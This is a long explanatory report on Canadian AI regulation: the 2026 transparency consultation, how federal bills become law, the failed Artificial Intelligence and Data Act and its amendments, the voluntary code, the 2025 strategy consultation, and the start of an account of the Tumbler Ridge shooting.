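# Canada's 2026 AI transparency consultation and the federal path to AI regulation

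## How Canada makes federal rules for AI, and what transparency means

From 23 July to 23 September 2026, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department for industrial and technology policy, asked the public how the government should make artificial intelligence more transparent. The Government of Canada (2026) named five subjects: AI-generated content, people's interactions with AI systems, information about how systems are built and what they can do, serious incidents, and AI agents, which take actions such as purchases for a user. Canada had no general AI law at the time because the only bill that would have created one, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), had died in Parliament in January 2025. The consultation left open whether Canada will legislate on AI transparency. *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*,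 ISED's discussion paper, says the government's AI strategy commits it to work on the subject but "does not predetermine the outcomes".

### How a federal bill becomes law

Much of the work on a government bill happens before anyone outside government sees the text. According to *The Legislative Process* (Barnes, 2025), a Library of Parliament publication, officials first decide whether a policy needs legislation. The minister may then let them consult businesses, provincial governments and others. If the minister still wants a law, the department writes a Memorandum to Cabinet, which asks ministers to approve the policy and gives the drafters instructions. A Cabinet committee reviews the memorandum, the full Cabinet ratifies the committee's report, and Department of Justice lawyers write the bill in English and French.

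What follows is public. Government bills usually start in the House of Commons, and the House of Commons of Canada's *Legislative Process* sets out the usual order:

1. At first reading a minister introduces the bill, without debate or a vote.
2. At second reading members debate its principle and general scope. They cannot change the text yet, but they vote on whether to send it to a committee.
3. The committee hears witnesses, then goes through the bill clause by clause. It can amend the text as long as it stays within the principle that the House has approved.
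4. The whole House considers further amendments at the report stage and votes on the final version at third reading.
5. The Senate takes the bill through a similar series of stages. If senators amend it, it goes back to the House, and the two chambers have to settle on identical wording.
6. The Governor General, or a deputy, gives royal assent, and the bill becomes an Act.
7. The Act comes into force on a date in its own text or on one that Cabinet fixes later by order. If the Act has no provision on the point, it takes effect on the day of assent.

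The last step can take many years. Barnes notes that some Acts went decades after royal assent without coming into force, until Parliament passed a law to repeal any that had waited ten years.

Statutes also tend to leave the details to regulations, which Cabinet or a minister can make under the Act without a new vote in Parliament. Departments normally publish a draft in the *Canada Gazette*, the government's official journal, and take comments before issuing the final version. Much of the substance of AI rules may be set by regulation, including the definition of AI and the size of company that has to comply. Ontario did this with a provincial law on AI in hiring. The legislature passed the law in March 2024, a later regulation defined "artificial intelligence" and exempted employers with fewer than 25 staff, and the AI requirement did not take effect until January 2026.

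### Why bills die

A government bill has to pass both chambers and receive royal assent before the parliamentary session ends. The Governor General ends a session by prorogation, on the prime minister's advice. Government bills without royal assent are then "entirely terminated", according to the House of Commons of Canada's *The Parliamentary Cycle*, and the government has to start again in the next session unless the House agrees to revive them at the stage they had reached. Bills from individual members carry over. When Parliament is dissolved for an election, all unfinished bills end, including those from individual members.

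Prorogation and elections have both interrupted privacy reform. Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* describes the privacy bill of June 2026 as the third attempt in six years to modernize the same law. Bill C-11 died when the government called an election in 2021. Bill C-27, the 2022 bill that contained AIDA, had reached committee when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025. The House could have reinstated it by motion in the new session, which was due to start on 24 March according to the Office of the Speaker of the House of Commons' *Prorogation* (2025), but the prime minister called an election the day before.

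The current session of Parliament began in May 2025 and was still running on 3 December 2026, the date of the House of Commons of Canada's *Journals No. 178* (2026), so prorogation had not yet ended any bill introduced in it. Bill C-36, the privacy bill, had first reading on 15 June 2026 and went into the summer with no second-reading debate, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026). The fixed-date rule would put the next general election in October 2029, though a prime minister can ask for one sooner.

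### What a consultation can and cannot do

ISED's consultation comes at the very start of this process, before there is a memorandum or a bill. Respondents therefore had no draft clauses to comment on, and their answers don't lead to a vote. In *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), ISED promised to review the submissions and publish a "What We Heard" report.

A parliamentary study differs from a consultation, although the same people often take part in both. In a study, a committee of MPs or senators from several parties questions witnesses and reports to its own chamber. A committee reviewing a bill can also change its wording. The law professor Geist (2026) drew on earlier appearances before one House committee and two Senate committees in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, a submission to ISED. The committees could question Geist directly, while the submission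 went to officials who advise a minister.

A consultation is much less binding than a bill, but it can also survive prorogation more easily. Prorogation shuts down committees, but ministers stay in office and their departments keep working, so a consultation can continue into the next session.

### Who may regulate what

The Constitution Act, 1867 divides lawmaking between Parliament and the provinces by subject, and it does not assign AI to either. Parliament legislates on criminal law, banking, telecommunications, copyright, and trade that concerns the country as a whole. The provinces legislate on "property and civil rights", which courts read to cover most contracts, consumer dealings and employment. They also run health care and schools.

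A federal AI law therefore has to rest on another federal power, and the trade power has limits. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada advised that Parliament could not use the trade power to pass a proposed national securities law, because the draft reached too far into the day-to-day regulation of one industry. A broad AI statute could meet the same objection, particularly if it governed how provincially regulated employers or hospitals use software. A duty on the companies that sell AI models across the country looks easier to defend, though no court has ruled on one.

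Federal and provincial governments can both regulate the same field, as they do with privacy. The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) is the federal privacy law for business. Where Cabinet has found a province's privacy law substantially similar to PIPEDA, as in Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia, the provincial law governs what most private companies do inside the province.

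### Laws that already reach AI

An organization that uses AI must still follow the laws that govern the activity it uses AI for. PIPEDA covers the collection, use and disclosure of personal information in commercial activity, so it applies when a retailer feeds customer records into a model. The Privacy Act covers how federal institutions handle personal information. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *OPC Submission to ISED consultation on a renewed AI strategy* (2025), the commissioner told the AI minister, Evan Solomon, that both laws "predate the modern digital economy". PIPEDA has no specific rule on automated decisions, but Bill C-36 would add one.

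The other federal laws on ISED's list work in much the same way. The Copyright Act protects creators against certain uses of their work, with exceptions, so it is the main law in disputes over what developers may copy to train a model. The Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits discrimination in federal services and federally regulated industries, including when a bank uses software to make a decision. The Criminal Code's fraud provisions apply to phone scams that use a synthetic voice. By July 2026 Parliament had also passed narrower measures against non-consensual sexualized deepfakes (Bill C-16) and AI-enabled election misinformation (Bill C-25). Among sector laws, the Food and Drugs Act covers AI in medical devices, and the Motor Vehicle Safety Act covers AI in cars.

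Ordinary civil liability applies too. In 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares.

None of these laws contains a general duty to tell people that AI is involved. ISED acknowledges that Canada does not currently require companies that build or use generative AI to disclose AI-generated content. The older laws let people complain of discrimination or misuse of personal data, but someone who never learns that software made a decision may not know there is anything to complain about.

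Ontario and Quebec have gone further in particular settings. Ontario's Working for Workers Four Act requires provincially regulated employers to disclose when they use AI to screen, assess or select job applicants. A separate Ontario law provides for AI accountability frameworks in the public sector. Since September 2023, Quebec's private-sector privacy act has covered decisions that a business bases exclusively on automated processing of personal information. The business must tell the person that the decision was made this way no later than when it announces the decision. If the person asks, it must also explain which personal information it used and the main factors behind the result. The business must give the person a chance to present their case to an employee who can review the decision.

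The Quebec rule gives more to the person affected, but the word "exclusively" narrows it, so it may not cover a lender whose employee reviews the software's recommendation before approving it. Ontario's duty still applies when a human makes the final choice, but applicants learn only that the employer uses AI, not how the AI weighs an application.

### Developers, deployers and users

Ontario and Quebec both put the duty on the organization that uses the software. Whether it belongs there depends on who holds the information. ISED distinguishes three parties. Developers build AI models and systems. Deployers integrate AI into the products, services and processes they offer or operate. Users are the individuals and organizations that ultimately use the result.

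Suppose a bank licenses a language model and turns it into a customer-service chatbot. The model's maker is the developer, the bank is the deployer and the customer is the user. The bank decides whether to tell customers they are talking to a machine, but it probably knows little about the text used to train the model. The developer knows about the training but may never deal with the bank's customers. One company can also be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it builds a model and offers it to the public as ChatGPT.

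Some of the people with the most at stake belong to none of these three groups. A job applicant whose résumé goes through a screening program, for example, never uses the program, so a rule that required disclosure only to users would not cover that applicant.

### What transparency means

ISED's broadest definition of transparency is the availability of information about when AI systems are in use, how they work, what they can do and where they fall short. That is too general to write a rule from. The five cases in the discussion paper are more useful because each involves a specific need. The first two columns below follow ISED's cases, and the third is an inference from the roles just described.

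| Who needs to know | What they need | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer talking to a customer-service chatbot | That the other party is an AI system | The deployer |
| A worker whose performance an algorithm assesses | Which factors count, and how to contest a decision | The employer as deployer, often with the developer's help |
| A business buying an AI product | Technical documentation on how the system was built and how to use it | The developer |
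| A regulator or auditor | The system's design and outputs, and who made which decisions about it | Developer and deployer, each in part |
| A researcher or civil society group | Aggregate data on how organizations deploy AI and what harms are emerging | No single company |

A single disclosure rule could not serve all five. The consumer needs one plain sentence at the start of a chat. That sentence is little help to the worker, who may already know that the employer uses software and wants to know why the score was low. The business buyer needs a long technical document that few consumers would read. Parts of it may be trade secrets, which a regulator can receive in confidence but a public notice would reveal. The researcher's needs are the hardest to meet through duties on individual companies, because the data becomes useful only once somebody collects it from many of them in a comparable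 form.

All five are also limited because information alone does not make a system safe or a decision fair. ISED says that transparency will not address every risk from AI. The worker who learns which factors went into a bad score still needs a way to get it changed.

### The instruments a government can choose from

Legislation is one option among several on ISED's list, and the department expects that a workable approach will probably combine them:

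- A statute can impose binding duties and attach penalties to them, with regulations to fill in the detail.
- A technical standard gives companies a common method, for example for documenting a system. It is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it compulsory. The Standards Council of Canada already accredits the bodies that certify companies against AI standards.
- A voluntary code binds only in the sense that companies sign it and may care about their reputation. Canada has had one for advanced generative AI since 2023.
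- Guidance describes good practice or explains how officials read the existing law.
- A procurement rule makes disclosure a condition of selling to the government, so it reaches suppliers and leaves everyone else alone.
- Research funding pays for things that the other instruments depend on, such as reliable ways to detect synthetic images. The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), a federal body, both funds and carries out research on AI safety.

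Only the first of these needs a new AI bill. The government can pursue the rest with its existing powers and money approved through Parliament's normal spending process. It could do a fair amount about transparency this way, but it would need legislation to impose a general duty of disclosure on unwilling companies.

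## 2022 to January 2025: the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The federal government has tried once to write general duties for AI companies into law. On 16 June 2022 François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, introduced Bill C-27, which contained three proposed statutes. One would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules, another would have created a tribunal to hear appeals under the new privacy law, and the third was AIDA. AIDA had no earlier version, but *Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), a summary for the Library of Parliament, traces the two privacy statutes to Bill C-11, which had died the year before.

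### An AI law inside a privacy bill

The New Democrats and the Conservatives wanted the House to deal with AI separately and asked the Speaker to split the second-reading vote. The Conservative MP Brad Vis later described AIDA as "something totally unrelated" to the rest of the bill. The government replied in a November 2022 speech that protecting privacy linked all three parts, and that together they would build confidence in how organizations use personal information, including in AI systems (openparliament.ca, 2022).

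The Speaker agreed to separate votes, which the House held on 24 April 2023. Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* lists the results as 205 to 109 on the privacy parts and 203 to 112 on AIDA. The whole bill then went to the House industry committee, so the same MPs had to study a rewrite of privacy law and Canada's first AI law together.

### How the bill would have worked

As tabled, AIDA defined an AI system broadly, as technology that processes data about human activities, at least partly autonomously, to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. The tabled text is archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, as *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022).

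The main duties would have fallen on the "person responsible" for a system, meaning anyone who designed it, developed it, made it available or managed its operation in the course of international or interprovincial trade. Several companies could therefore be responsible for one system. ISED gave an example in a March 2023 companion document, reproduced in AGORA's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. A university researcher publishes a model, Firm A trains it on its own data and sells the result as a high-impact system, and Firm B buys the system and runs it. The researcher would have had no duties, because the work was not commercial and a model alone is not a complete system. Firm A would have had to test the system and document it for buyers. Firm B would have had to check that its use fit the limits Firm A had documented, monitor the system and publish a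 description of it.

Each person responsible for a system had to determine whether it was high-impact, but the bill left the criteria to regulations that Cabinet would write only after the bill passed. In the companion document, ISED listed factors it expected to use, including the severity of possible harm, the scale of use, whether people could realistically opt out, and how well another law already dealt with the risk. It also gave examples of systems it had in mind, including job and credit screening, biometric identification, content recommendation and autonomous driving.

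For a high-impact system, the person responsible had to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or "biased output", then monitor whether the safeguards worked. Harm meant physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual. Biased output meant adverse treatment, without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex. ISED explained "justification" with an example from lending. A lender could consider income, even though it correlates with race and gender, because it is relevant to credit. Using proxies for race to judge creditworthiness would not have been justified.

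The Act would have provided transparency mainly through public descriptions of high-impact systems. Whoever made such a system available would have had to explain on a website, in plain language, its intended use, the kinds of content or decisions it was meant to produce, and the safeguards. Whoever ran the system would have had to publish the same information about its actual use. A job applicant could therefore have looked up an employer's screening program, but the Act would not have required anyone to tell the applicant that the employer used one.

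The person responsible also had to notify the minister "as soon as feasible" if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. The bill did not define material harm, and Charland and colleagues noted that its meaning would also depend on regulations.

The minister would have enforced the act, and could have ordered a company to hand over records, pay for an audit, fix problems the audit found, or stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The AI and Data Commissioner would have been a senior official in the minister's department, with whatever powers the minister delegated. The law firm Blakes contrasted this role with that of the Privacy Commissioner, who is independent and answers to Parliament.

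Breaking any of these duties was an offence, though a company could defend itself by showing due diligence. The bill also created three crimes that required intent or recklessness: building or running an AI system with personal information known to come from an offence, releasing a system that was likely to cause serious harm and then caused it, and releasing a system to defraud the public. The maximum fine for a company was the greater of the dollar amount and the share of its gross global revenue shown below.

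| Offence | Maximum on indictment | Maximum on summary conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Breaching the duties, or obstructing or misleading the minister or an auditor | $10 million or 3% | $5 million or 2% |
| The three crimes | $25 million or 5% | $20 million or 4% |

Individuals who committed one of the three crimes also faced up to five years less a day in prison. Cabinet could add administrative penalties, which a regulator can impose without a trial, but ISED meant to wait until companies had adjusted to the law. It planned to spend the first years on education and voluntary compliance.

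AIDA would have taken effect at least two years after royal assent, and no sooner than 2025. ISED expected to take six months to consult on regulations, a year to draft them, three months to consult on the drafts and another three to bring them into force.

### The amendments of November 2023

The committee opened its hearings on 26 September 2023, and Champagne told members that day that the government was prepared to amend the bill. Two days later, opposition MPs halted a hearing just after the Privacy Commissioner's opening remarks and passed a motion demanding the text of the amendments (Tech Newsday, *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on privacy, AI bills*, 2023). The AIDA amendments arrived on 28 November with a letter and a long rationale, in which ISED (2023) acknowledged that clarity had been the most consistent request from stakeholders and MPs.

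The amendments replaced the missing criteria with a schedule of seven uses that would make a system high-impact:

1. Decisions about employment, from recruitment to termination.
2. Decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, at what cost and with what priority.
3. Biometric identification, except to confirm a person's identity with their consent, and the use of biometric data to assess behaviour or state of mind.
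4. Moderating or ranking content on online platforms, including search engines and social media.
5. Health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices that the Food and Drugs Act already covers.
6. Decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the individuals before them.
7. Assistance to police and other peace officers in law enforcement.

Cabinet could have changed the list by regulation, after considering how severe the effects would be, who would bear them and whether another law was already adequate.

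ISED also replaced the "person responsible" with separate duties for each role. The developer of a model intended for a high-impact system would prepare a model card, a document describing the model to companies that build on it. The company that put the finished system on the market would assess its impacts, test the safeguards and write an operating manual. The company that ran the system would have people oversee it, collect feedback from users and publish the plain-language description. This division addressed much of developers' earlier objection to being held responsible for what happened after they handed over a system.

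Generative AI had become far more prominent since the minister tabled the bill, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The original text had no separate rules for such systems. The amendments added a "general-purpose system" category for systems designed to be used or adapted for many purposes in many fields. Before releasing one, a company had to assess the harm it could foreseeably cause, set up safeguards and test them, and describe the system's capabilities and limitations in plain language. A qualified third party then had to assess whether the company had met these requirements. If the system was open to the public, the description had to go online. Whoever ran the system had to keep monitoring it, because ISED expected people to find uses the developer had not anticipated.

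A company whose general-purpose system generated text, images, audio or video also had to make "best efforts" to ensure that the public could identify the output as AI-generated, either unaided or with free software. ISED had in mind techniques such as watermarking, which places a detectable signal in the content. It asked only for best efforts because watermarking was still unreliable, and it kept a power to require specific measures by regulation as the techniques improved.

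The duty covered only general-purpose systems, so a tool built solely to clone voices might have escaped it. It also did little for people shown in sexual deepfakes, because a label does not stop an image from circulating. At a January 2024 hearing of the House of Commons industry committee (*INDU Committee Meeting*, 2024), an MP asked whether the bill dealt adequately with deepfake nudes. Andrew Clement, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, said it did not. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the same university, said the bill was not clear enough about monitoring what AI systems produce.

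The rule on chatbots applied to every AI system in interprovincial or international trade, whether or not it was high-impact. If someone communicating with a system could foreseeably take it for a person, the company running it had to make sure that it identified itself as AI clearly and without delay. Consumer products that carried a prominent written notice were exempt, which might have covered a talking toy, for example.

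Incident reporting changed as well. A company running a high-impact or general-purpose system had to investigate if it had reasonable grounds to suspect the system had caused serious harm, or that the safeguards against it were failing. If the suspicion proved right, the company had to shut the system down until it had better safeguards, report to the Commissioner, and notify the Commissioner again when it restarted the system. ISED meant these requirements to cover near misses, where only luck or outside intervention had prevented the harm.

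### Objections and replies

The amendments did not end the opposition, partly because the most common complaint was about the process the government had used to write the bill. *Canadians deserve to be protected from AI overreach* (2023), from the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), announced an open letter to Champagne from 45 organizations, experts and academics, including ICLMG. By April 2024, nearly 60 signatories, including companies, were asking the government to withdraw AIDA, according to CMPAC (2024), a Canadian Muslim advocacy group that signed. ICLMG (2024) and the other signatories wrote that the government had consulted them inadequately or not at all, and that the result "lacks democratic legitimacy". The Canadian Chamber of Commerce also wanted more consultation, according to the passage of the letter at Policy Commons. The Assembly of First Nations was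 among the groups that thought litigation was likely without proper consultation, according to The Hill Times' *AI bill 'democratically illegitimate' and litigation 'likely' without proper consultations*.

The government answered that it had consulted a great deal. Champagne (2023) sent the committee a list of 314 meetings on the bill and related issues, and his parliamentary secretary, Ryan Turnbull, promised two years of consultation on the regulations. Clement counted 223 meetings with businesses on Champagne's list, including 36 with US technology giants, compared with nine with Canadian civil society organizations.

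The list includes some critics. Officials met Clement three times and ICLMG once. The earliest meeting was on 23 June 2022, a week after the minister tabled the bill, so the list does not show any consultation before then. A defender of the bill told the committee that the idea had come from the minister's AI advisory committee of industry experts (openparliament.ca). Another witness told the House of Commons committee that there was no public record of the advisory committee's discussions.

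The amendments could not make up for the lack of consultation, and they made things worse for some groups. According to ICLMG's *Key stakeholders call for withdrawal of controversial AI legislation*, some had to rework submissions they had already prepared on the original text. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, pointed out that neither the bill nor the amendments mentioned Indigenous peoples' right to data sovereignty, or control over their own data.

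The amendments went much further in addressing the objection that Parliament was voting on an outline. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2023) described widespread unease that AIDA was "nothing but a shell of a bill", and did not think the companion document had resolved it. ISED argued that regulations could be more precise than a statute and easier to update. The seven classes met most of the objection, because a company could now read the schedule and get a fair idea of whether it had a high-impact system. Papernot said the new definitions "seem to be moving in the right direction". But the contents of a model card and the method for assessing impacts still depended on regulations, and the amendments did not define the "serious harm" that would trigger an incident report.

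Critics also objected to placing the regulator inside the department that promotes the AI industry. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) publicized a letter asking the government to end ISED's sole jurisdiction over AI regulation. Law360 reported that Tim McSorley of ICLMG told a press event the minister had "competing roles", promoting AI's economic benefits while policing its risks. A witness before the House of Commons committee compared the arrangement to nuclear agencies that had to both promote and regulate their industry. Vass Bednar of McMaster University suggested making the commissioner an officer of Parliament.

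ISED argued that AI regulation was so new that policy and enforcement had to develop together under one minister, at least in the early years. It also pointed out that independent prosecutors, rather than the minister, would decide whether to lay charges. The amendments would have given the Commissioner some independence, with powers to audit, enter business premises, test systems, and refuse a minister's request for an audit if there were no reasonable grounds for one. But the Commissioner would still have worked inside ISED, and the minister would have kept the power to order a system off the market. Clement told the committee that the amendments did not go "anywhere near far enough".

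Industry worried about cost and uncertainty. ISED acknowledged in the companion document that many people in the AI field feared inflexible rules, and in 2023 it reported complaints that AIDA would duplicate existing regulation. It said small firms would not need the governance structures of a large company and would get help to comply. The amendments wrote some of this into the bill by requiring the Commissioner to consider a business's size in enforcement. They also added the cost of a third-party assessment before release, which the original bill had not required. Small developers of general-purpose systems were not exempt from the assessment.

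The last major objection was that AIDA did not apply to federal institutions, or to products and activities under the control of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies. McSorley warned of a double standard. ISED replied that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms already binds government more tightly than business, and that federal departments follow a Treasury Board directive on automated decisions. It added that AIDA would cover commercial systems sold to police, courts and health authorities. The final two classes in the schedule made this explicit for courts and police. AIDA would still not have covered a system that a federal department built for itself.

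Clement had also asked for the law to recognize collective harm, such as damage to a community or to public debate. Under the amendments, Cabinet would have considered effects on society when it revised the list of classes, but the definition of harm still referred only to individuals.

### The voluntary code of 2023

While the committee studied AIDA, ISED prepared a code of conduct that did not need Parliament's approval. Champagne's list of meetings includes six roundtables on the code in August and September 2023, the last of which included Microsoft, Google, IBM, Amazon Web Services, BlackBerry and Anthropic. Champagne announced the Code on 27 September (Global News, 2023), one day after he appeared before the committee. The Code applies to advanced generative AI systems, and the government presented it as a stopgap until a law took effect.

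The Code's transparency commitments resemble the amendments that followed two months later. Developers who sign agree to publish information about what their systems can and cannot do, describe the types of data used for training, and provide a reliable and free way to detect content their systems generate. Companies that manage a system agree to identify it clearly and prominently as AI if people could mistake it for a human. The commitment on training data went further than AIDA, which would have required companies to keep records about data but not to publish them.

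BlackBerry, Cohere, OpenText and Telus were among the first signatories. IBM joined in December 2023, and the number of signatories passed 40 in early 2025. Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic were not on the initial list, although all four had attended the September roundtable.

The best-known refusal came from Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify. He wrote on X that Canada needed more builders, not more referees, and that other countries could do the regulating. Shopify had already had a chance to give its views. Champagne himself is recorded as attending only two of the 314 meetings on his list, and one was with Shopify, sixteen days before the announcement.

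Little is known about whether signatories keep their commitments. The Code has no regulator or penalties, and ISED does not appear to have published an assessment of compliance. Outsiders can check some commitments, such as whether a chatbot identifies itself as AI, but they have no comparable way to tell whether a published account of training data is complete. When a company does keep its commitments, the Code may not be the reason, because some foreign laws now require similar disclosures.

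### How the bill ended

In their April 2024 letter, the critics called the committee's job of studying privacy and AI together "daunting, perhaps impossible". The committee held 34 meetings on Bill C-27 between 26 September 2023 and 26 September 2024. It heard witnesses first, then began clause-by-clause review in April 2024, starting with the privacy provisions. It never reached AIDA, so it never voted on the minister's amendments to it. The bill was still in committee when prorogation ended the session on 6 January 2025. Bill C-36 took up the privacy part in June 2026, but the government has not reintroduced AIDA.

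With the minister's amendments, AIDA would have covered, at least partly, four of the five topics in ISED's 2026 consultation. The duties on AI-generated content and chatbots were only in those amendments. Neither the bill nor the amendments included anything specific to AI agents, which were not yet a common product in 2023.

| Topic in the 2026 consultation | What the amended AIDA would have required | What it left out |
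|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content | Best efforts by makers of general-purpose systems to let the public identify output as AI-generated | Single-purpose generators; labelling by the platforms where content spreads |
| Interaction with AI | Notice to anyone who could mistake an AI system for a person | Notice to people whom a system assesses without communicating with them |
| Information about AI systems | Public descriptions of high-impact and public general-purpose systems; model cards and manuals for business customers | Publication of training data |
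| Serious incidents | Reports to the Commissioner on high-impact and general-purpose systems | A definition of serious harm; a public record of incidents |
| AI agents | Nothing specific, though the general-purpose duties could have applied to some agents | Any way to identify an agent or trace its actions |

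## 2025 to June 2026: from a general AI law to a national strategy

Prime Minister Mark Carney's government created a ministry of artificial intelligence and digital innovation in May 2025, according to CPA Ontario, the province's accounting body. Evan Solomon became Canada's first AI minister. Officials at ISED, the department that had written AIDA, continued to do the policy work, but the new minister had different priorities.

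### Why Solomon did not revive AIDA

In his first speech as minister, in June 2025, Solomon said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and make sure the economy benefited from AI. His main argument, according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025), was that international attempts to constrain AI had not worked because the United States and China did not want to accept limits, and that it would be a "waste of time" for Canada to act alone. He also warned that laws that held back innovation could cause a "terrible productivity loss", according to BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*.

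Both arguments had weak points. The European Union had passed its AI Act in 2024, so Canada would not have been the only jurisdiction with a general AI law, though it would have moved ahead of its largest trading partner. On productivity, Solomon said AI adoption could raise gross domestic product by up to 8 percent, but BetaKit compared this claim with a National Bureau of Economic Research study of 7,000 workplaces that found only limited gains from chatbots.

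Solomon said Bill C-27 was "not gone" but that the government would have to re-examine it, and that new rules would come in steps, starting with privacy and data. Later that month he told The Logic, a business news outlet, that the government would not reintroduce AIDA wholesale. It was considering which parts to revive and would consult on any new rules, Hemmadi (2025) reported. Some people in the industry wanted more, including Mike Murchison, who runs the customer-service AI company Ada. He argued for bringing back Bill C-27 with measures to widen access to AI and stricter transparency requirements for the government's own systems.

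By October Solomon was open to regulating specific, urgent problems, though he still rejected a wide-ranging approach, according to The Canadian Press' *Solomon considering age restrictions for chatbots in privacy bill* (2025). He said his privacy bill could include, for example, age restrictions for chatbots and a right to have deepfakes deleted.

This approach allowed action on a known harm without first settling how to regulate AI in general. It worked less well for duties that apply to many kinds of AI system. For example, AIDA would have required companies to report serious incidents, a duty that does not fit easily into a privacy bill or a criminal law on deepfakes.

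### The October 2025 consultation

From 1 to 31 October 2025, ISED ran a consultation on a new national AI strategy, asking 26 questions on eight themes, from research talent to security. In his June speech, Solomon had said the government would not go into "a little black box", consult 5,000 people and come up with a purely Canadian regulatory solution. The October consultation was more than twice that size, although it was about a strategy rather than a law. Solomon also appointed a task force of 28 people from business, universities and other organizations to advise on the same themes.

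The government published the consultation results on 2 February 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). ISED's summary, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), reports more than 11,300 respondents and over 64,600 answers. The task force members wrote 32 reports, and the department also received close to 300 policy papers and letters outside the questionnaire. ISED called it the largest public consultation in its history.

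The respondents were not a representative sample, and ISED knew little about most of them. About 83 percent answered as individuals. Only 1,860 named their sector, and 35 percent of those worked in information technology or cybersecurity. ISED's web page on the results, *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, gives the 35 percent figure but not how few people answered the question. Quebec has more than a fifth of Canada's population but accounted for 7.6 percent of the roughly 3,100 respondents who gave a location.

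On safety and trust, respondents asked for clear disclosure of when organizations use AI, independent audits, and certification standards that vary with risk. Many were strongly sceptical of generative AI and wanted strict regulation with penalties. The task force reports included proposals for public dashboards, trust labels and independent auditing platforms to monitor AI in use. ISED also recorded the experts' calls for incident reporting in its section on security.

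ISED concluded that there was "general consensus" that public trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance. That is fair at a high level, but Geist (2026) compared the task force reports with the government's summary and found far less consensus among the experts on regulation. Some wanted to move quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment, put Canadian firms at a disadvantage and try to govern technology that Canada does not control. Geist wrote that the government's account largely omitted these disagreements.

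Journalists who went back to the original material also found more division. BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* described nearly 350 pages of recommendations as a "fractured but urgent road map". Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of Cohere, Canada's best-known maker of language models, was a member of the group on safety and public trust. She treated negative public sentiment as a threat to investment and wrote that Canada had to tackle it aggressively. BetaKit's separate keyword analysis of the public's answers, *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, found that ethical harms came up about as often as economic growth.

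### How ISED analysed the answers

ISED used AI for much of the analysis. It ran the answers through SimpleSurvey, a survey tool that detects keywords, topics and sentiment, and through its own system, which used language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models cleaned up the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes. Staff checked the work at several stages and required the system to put at least 90 percent of answers in the right category. At 90 percent, it would have misplaced about 6,500 of the 64,600 answers. ISED also used the system's output to draft the summary, taking some passages directly.

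Solomon defended the method on 5 February 2026 before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. He said that AI had allowed officials to do in eight days what could have taken eight months (*Evidence*, 2026). Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois MP, pointed out that ISED had accepted anonymous responses, so nobody could be sure they all came from real people. He also quoted Jonathan Roberge, a professor at Quebec's Institut national de la recherche scientifique, who compared asking AI to report on AI to "a dog chewing its own tail".

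Solomon told the committee that "real humans" had been involved and that he and his team had personally read the task force reports. According to the summary, ISED had used the same AI-assisted method on those reports as on the public's answers. Both statements can be true, but a listener could easily have taken Solomon to mean that the government used AI only on the public's answers.

BetaKit's opinion piece *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* argued that the methodology would have had difficulty in scientific peer review and that it undercut the strategy's aim of building trust. ISED published the task force reports and a dataset of the public's answers, so readers could check the summary against the originals, as BetaKit did. However, they could not tell from the dataset whether a person or a program had written an anonymous answer.

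The other main complaint was about speed. Thériault read the committee part of an open letter from 160 academics, lawyers, civil society groups and others, who objected to the "contrived urgency" of the deadline, leading questions that favoured business interests, and the lack of human rights and civil liberties representatives on the task force. When asked how many signatories he had met, Solomon said he did not know who they were. The letter led to a rival public consultation, which stayed open until mid-March, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*.

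Law professor Teresa Scassa thought the timelines were unrealistic for everyone. She pointed out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the public got no extension, even though the task force reports did not appear until February. Short deadlines favour those with time and resources. The haste also seems to have gained the government little, since ISED published the summary three months after the consultation closed and the strategy took another four months.

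### Tumbler Ridge

Five days after Solomon appeared before the ethics committee, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then five children and a teacher at a secondary school. She then killed herself. Police said about 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

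In June 2025, OpenAI's systems for detecting misuse, including the furthering of violence, had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account, and the company had banned it. OpenAI did not tell the police. It said it had found no credible or imminent planning, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. mass shooting, minister says* (2026). Its policy was to refer a user only if the activity pointed to "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company said it avoided over-enforcement partly because an unexpected police visit can be distressing, according to SeekYourSounds.

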